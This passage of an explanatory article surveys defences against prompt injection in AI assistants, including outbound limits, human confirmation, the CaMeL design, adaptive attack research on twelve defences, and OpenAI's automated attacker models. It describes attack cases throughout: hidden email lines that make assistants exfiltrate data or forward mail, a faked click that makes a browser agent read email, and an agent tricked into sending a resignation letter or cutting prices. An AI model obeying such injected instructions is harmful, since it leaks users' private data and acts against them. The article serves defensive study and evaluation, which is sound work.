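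A system can also separate the conditions in time. According to a paper on secure agent design that Willison quotes, once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. For example, an assistant might be allowed to load web pages until it opens an email from outside, then lose that ability for the rest of the session. This rule would have blocked EchoLeak if it had also covered images. However, it would also prevent users from having the assistant read a supplier's email and then look up the supplier's website in the same session.

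### Outbound limits that cover every service

The history of Copilot suggests a stricter rule for outgoing requests, under which no part of the system should contact an address that the model has written unless the final destination is approved. The rule has to apply to the browser, to Teams and Bing when they fetch something for Copilot, to the service that processes stored documents, and to the sandbox. A service that forwards requests has to check where each one ends up, because even an approved service can forward a request to an unapproved destination.

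The network block has to be enforced outside the sandbox where the code runs, because a program can ignore a setting that routes its traffic through a proxy. If the surrounding network drops every packet that isn't going to an approved server, the code can't bypass the block by changing its own settings.

Amazon chose a blunter fix when researchers found a similar flaw in its workplace assistant, Amazon Q for Business. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon stopped displaying links. This is less convenient, but users can often manage without clickable links, and the developer no longer has to recognise every way of writing one. The fix doesn't cover background services or code, so it would have left open two of ReLeak's routes for getting data out.

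These limits are hard to maintain in a product as large as Microsoft 365. Each new feature that previews, converts or checks content may fetch a URL, and the team that builds it may not think of it as part of Copilot. Planting a fake secret in a mailbox and monitoring an outside server for it would reveal some of these leaks before an attacker finds them.

### Asking a person first

In the ReLeak attacks, Copilot sent data out without requiring the victim's confirmation. A confirmation step would have given the victim a chance to stop the theft, but only if the software detected that data was leaving. Loading a picture or saving a document looks routine, and few people would accept having to confirm each one. The confirmation therefore needs to appear when private data is about to go to a new outside destination, and to show both the data and the destination.

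People also approve things they shouldn't. Zscaler says the site selling the fake licence key tried to scam developers as well as agents, and a developer who sees a request to pay $3 to fix an error might well agree. Frequent approval requests make this worse, much as false alerts do for a bank's staff.

The software must also verify that a person gave the approval. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it did not check that the click was real, so another browser extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's email and calendar. The flaw was worse for users who had turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking.

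### Planning before reading

Training can make models less likely to follow injected instructions, but the same model still processes the attacker's text and determines what actions to take. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a design that separates these two tasks. Willison calls it a promising new direction.

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to send her flatmate Ben the amount due on the latest electricity bill, and the email with the bill contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward all her correspondence to a stranger. One model, the planner, sees only the tenant's request. It writes a short program:

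1. Find the latest email from the electricity company.
2. Extract the amount due, as a number.
3. Send that number to Ben's address in the tenant's contacts.

A second model carries out the extraction in step 2. It reads the email, including the hidden line, but it has no tools and can return only a number. Ordinary software runs the program and passes the number to step 3. The hidden line can't add a fourth step, however it is worded, because the planner finished the program before the email was opened.

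The hidden line could still make the second model return 840 instead of 84, and Ben would receive the wrong amount. CaMeL restricts what the assistant does with the email's contents but does not guarantee that they are true.

Fixing the program in advance isn't always enough. If the tenant asks the assistant to send the bill to whatever address her landlord gives in his latest email, an attacker who forges that email can choose the recipient. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the labels before any tool runs. If the new address isn't among the bill's permitted readers, the software refuses or asks the tenant.

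In principle, the same check would have stopped EchoLeak. A secret from a company document would carry a label limiting it to employees, so the check would block any request to an outside server for an image whose address contained the secret. But the check works only if every fetch goes through it, including those made by Teams, Bing and the background services, so CaMeL still needs complete outbound limits around it.

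Debenedetti and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as handling email, banking and travel bookings. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for a system with no defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Seven points is a small loss for a guarantee, though the benchmark's tasks may be easier to plan in advance than everyday work. The planner can plan almost nothing for a request such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", because the right steps depend on emails it isn't allowed to read.

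Somebody also has to write the rules about who may receive what. Users face constant approval requests if the rules are too strict, and the guarantee protects very little if they are too loose. Writing them would be easier for a company that already keeps its file permissions in good order.

### Whether the flaw can be fixed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), it explains why comparing the two attacks is misleading. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation inside it, so it has to infer which text is an instruction.

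CaMeL doesn't refute this, because it leaves the model as easy to fool as before and limits the damage with ordinary software. The centre similarly recommends treating the model as a component that outsiders can confuse, and restricting what it can do when it handles their text. It says a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is too high. For a company that uses Copilot, that could mean keeping its most sensitive files, such as the plans for an unannounced merger, where Copilot can't search them, even for employees who are allowed to read them.

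## Attacks found by AI models, and the defences they defeated

ReLeak used AI agents to write and test its malicious emails. Other researchers and companies now search for attacks in much the same way. An attacker model writes an input, the target system processes it, and a judge, usually another model, scores the result. The attacker model receives the score and tries again. White Circle tested image generators this way.

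Suppose an attacker model is trying to hide a line in an emailed electricity bill that makes the tenant's assistant forward her mail. The assistant ignores the first version, and the judge scores it 1 out of 10. The assistant considers forwarding the mail after reading the second version but doesn't, and the judge scores it 4. Both attacks fail, but the attacker model can use the scores to choose which one to improve. If the judge could answer only yes or no, both versions would get the same result and the search would be close to guesswork.

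According to OpenAI, early automated attackers often repeated known tricks or invented new ones that didn't work. OpenAI found that more capable models help because they are better at thinking up goals for an attack and judging whether it has succeeded.

### What repetition does to a low success rate

Automation matters most when attempts rarely succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The table shows how many attempts an attacker needs at different success rates.

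| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

If a defence makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That may discourage someone who types each attack by hand, but not someone who uses a program to make the attempts.

The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. An average attack success rate of 1% over 100 tasks could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of success on every task, in which case 100 attempts at any one task have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It could also mean that attacks always succeed on one task and never on the other 99. In that case, 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task have only a 1% chance of succeeding, the same as a single attempt.

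OpenAI found that an attacker model that saw the results of its earlier attempts got a target model to break its rules more often than one that used the same number of queries on independent attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used such searches on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They complained that designers usually test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a weak general-purpose search that takes no account of how the defence works. The 12 defences use four approaches:

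- Prompting: Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds wording that an automated search has tuned to block known jailbreaks.
- Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are safety classifiers that look for attacks.
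- Secrets: Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the untrusted text, and raises an alarm if it fails. MELON runs the assistant again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant makes the same tool calls, the untrusted text probably caused them.

The team had four methods of attack. Gradient attacks work well on images but are slow and unreliable on text. One well-known version takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token ending, and the researchers used it only against RPO.

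Their second method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacker model's weights so that high-scoring attacks become more likely. For each test item, the attacker model had 32 sessions of five attempts and could read the designers' paper on the defence. The third method, search, keeps a pool of promising attacks, has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite some of them, and scores the new versions, without changing any weights. It used up to 800 queries.

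The fourth method was a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 human entrants. Nobody told them which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

### What the attackers found

Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences. The table covers the seven defences that they added to existing models and attacked by search. They used 80 test cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark of assistant tasks also used to test CaMeL. The "fixed attack" is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

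| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
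| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search broke the undefended model in 75% of cases. The fixed attack therefore could not show whether any of the defences helped.

PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it. Developers would probably not keep a filter that blocks so much legitimate work in a real product. The Protect AI figures leave out some test cases that the others include, so its 81% doesn't mean it made GPT-5 Mini easier to attack.

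In Nasr and colleagues' tests on GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47% without reducing the number of tasks completed. This doesn't quite fit their claim that the prompting defences made models no more robust. The search's results varied a lot between runs, however, so part of the drop may be luck. The researchers also think a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini much more often.

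The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the search attack reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO (the gradient attack reached 96%) and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

Most of the winning attacks were fairly ordinary. Many presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, much as the emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak looked like routine office correspondence. A filter that blocked such text would also block a lot of real correspondence. On a quick inspection, Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in the search's output that people hadn't already published.

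People were still collectively better attackers than the search. In the 29 scenarios that both tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against a single run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

### How to test a defence fairly

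Nasr and colleagues draw rules for testing defences from this. A fixed list of attacks is a poor test because designers can tune a defence to it, even without meaning to. The attacker should know how the defence works and have plenty of computing power. Automated attacks are necessary but not enough, and designers shouldn't make beating a particular one their goal, since that turns it into another fixed test. People should attack the defence too, starting with its designers, who should also make it easy for others to try.

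The last rule concerns the judge. When the researchers attacked StruQ, their attacker model found that repeating a phrase many times raised its score, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The higher score proved nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand.

Nasr and colleagues did not test designs such as CaMeL, which settle the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Five of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL. The team recommends testing such designs on scenarios where the plan depends on what the assistant reads.

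### What defenders can say in reply

Some designers respond to a successful attack by patching the defence. Carlini (2024) describes breaking an image-classifier defence published at a leading security conference by changing one line of its evaluation code. The defence's designers added a new component, he broke the revised version by changing another line, and they began work on a further fix. A patch that stops only the attack that prompted it has passed a fixed test containing a single attack.

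A better reply is that real attackers don't have unlimited tries or a copy of the defence's design. Nasr and colleagues accept that they didn't measure how hard each defence is to break. They follow a security tradition, dating back to the 19th century, of assuming the enemy knows the system.

The results suggest that neither advantage was decisive. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 14 and 46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, and between 38 and 110 on GPT-5 Mini. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with full information about it.

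A more serious difference is that the search received the target's output as feedback after every attempt, along with the filter's confidence score when there was a filter. A stranger who emails the tenant a false bill sees neither, but can often subscribe to the same assistant and practise on it, as the EchoLeak team could have done with its own Copilot account.

Defences can also make attacks succeed less often without stopping them. In one scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1% of the human entrants' submissions succeeded with no defence, compared with 0.4% against MELON. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 6 tries for an even chance of at least one success with no defence, and 173 against MELON.

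That comparison is rough because entrants submitted different attacks in the two conditions. With PromptGuard, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter can't make the same text more likely to succeed, so the entrants must have sent better attacks.

A company whose agent can spend money or read everyone's mail should plan for the attacker that Nasr and colleagues assume. For a low-risk chatbot, knowing how the attack success rate grows with the number of tries is more useful, and designers could publish that curve alongside the worst case. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection because they stop careless attackers.

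### OpenAI's trained attackers

Developers can run the same searches on their own products before anyone else does. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, has an agent that reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that users posted examples of successful prompt injections soon after the browser launched in October 2025.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an attacker model that the company trained by reinforcement learning. The model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the browser agent would produce in response. The model can revise the attack several times before submitting it. OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from outsiders, so its own attacker gets better feedback than outside attackers do.

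In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained the agent against the new attacks and released the updated version to all Atlas users. It published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

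In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a larger version of the same idea, and this time published a paper with figures. It trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for a main model's reinforcement learning. The attacker may alter only one thing the target reads, such as a search result or email, and has a limited number of queries.

GPT-Red's self-play avoids one mistake that Nasr and colleagues found in the three training defences, which learned from attacks prepared in advance. It keeps producing new attacks, as Mądry and colleagues' training did for image classifiers. However, when OpenAI trained an attacker against only one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the company used many targets with different weaknesses. A large collection of attacks may also contain the same one many times. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding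 the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack.

OpenAI reran a 2025 public competition against GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human entrants. The human figure is compatible with the competition in which people beat every scenario, because OpenAI reports it as an average, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as beaten if any one person succeeded. GPT-5.5, with no special training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test its attacks first. Much of GPT-Red's lead may therefore come from practising on the target.

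### How far outsiders can check GPT-Red

The published results for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's help, depend heavily on which attacks are used. OpenAI says only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeed. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the rate for stronger injections at about 3.8%. At that rate, 18 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that some of the strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6.

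All these figures come from OpenAI, which keeps GPT-Red private, so nobody else can repeat the tests. The company says the 3.8% figure overstates the danger because the test left out the safeguards around the model. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack saved from the 2025 competition, but the people who wrote those attacks had no chance to adapt them to the new model.

Some outside evidence suggests that GPT-Red finds real weaknesses. One attack it discovered uses text that looks like the target's own reasoning, which the target then treats as reliable. A team unconnected to OpenAI found nearly the same attack at about the same time, during a public contest to find flaws in one of OpenAI's open models. OpenAI says that GPT-Red found the attack first, and it has since credited the other team's work in its paper.

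The other team also found the weakness, without GPT-Red, which counts against OpenAI's belief that its computing power will keep it ahead of attackers. Chris Choquette-Choo, who worked on GPT-Red, told MIT Technology Review that copying it would not be trivial. That is probably true, but an attacker could find a single weakness without copying it.

GPT-Red has also attacked a live system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. After practising on a close simulation, the model got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. The test was small, but it shows that an attack practised in simulation can work on a live system.

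GPT-Red can draw a convincing shop receipt with a false web address on it, but it is weaker at attacks that use images or take several turns of conversation, and has had less training on them. The low rates for GPT-5.6 are therefore only weak evidence that it resists attacks through images.

### Making each attempt cost more

OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully "solved", and aims to make attacks more expensive. An attack is profitable on average only if each attempt costs less than the gain multiplied by the chance of success. If a theft is worth $1,000 and one attempt in 100 succeeds, each attempt must cost less than $10. Atlas's logged-out mode reduces the gain by having the agent browse without the user's accounts, and other measures raise the cost of each attempt.

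The simplest defence is a rate limit. An attacker who needs 299 attempts but can make only 20 a day needs 15 days, which gives the developer time to notice the attack.

Account bans can be powerful even when detection is poor. Suppose that an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and that the service detects one failed attempt in five and bans the account at once. The chance of success before a ban is then

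0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2),

or about 4.8%. The attacker would need about 14 accounts for an even chance. Free accounts that take a minute to open make this a small obstacle, whereas accounts that require a verified phone number or payment card make it a larger one.

Bans and rate limits work better against jailbreaks than against prompt injections, because an attacker who sends a false bill to trick a tenant's AI assistant doesn't use the tenant's account. A mail service could limit suspicious messages from one sender, but it can't limit how often the attacker tests them on their own copy of an open model.

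A service can also store past queries and check new ones against them, which may reveal an automated search because it produces many slightly different versions of the same text. *Adversarial Markov Games* (2023) shows that attackers can adapt to this defence too. In that study of image classifiers, attackers used reinforcement learning to adjust the attack and their evasion of the detector together. An attacker could also spread the attempts over many accounts, so the service would have to compare queries from different users, which raises privacy problems.

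Hiding information from attackers also slows them. A product that shows users the filter's confidence score gives an automated search the feedback it would otherwise need a judge to produce. Honest users need to know when a filter has blocked their message, but they rarely need to know how close it came to passing.

Fast patching shortens how long a discovered attack is useful. Microsoft took up to 109 days to fix the ReLeak flaws. OpenAI describes its work on Atlas as a "rapid response loop", in which a newly found attack leads to new training and changes to the surrounding safeguards, but it hasn't said how long this takes.

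A slight change to an attack may get past a quick patch. To fix weaknesses more broadly, OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person has found and asks it for every variation. Any company with a capable model could do this on a smaller scale before releasing a patch.
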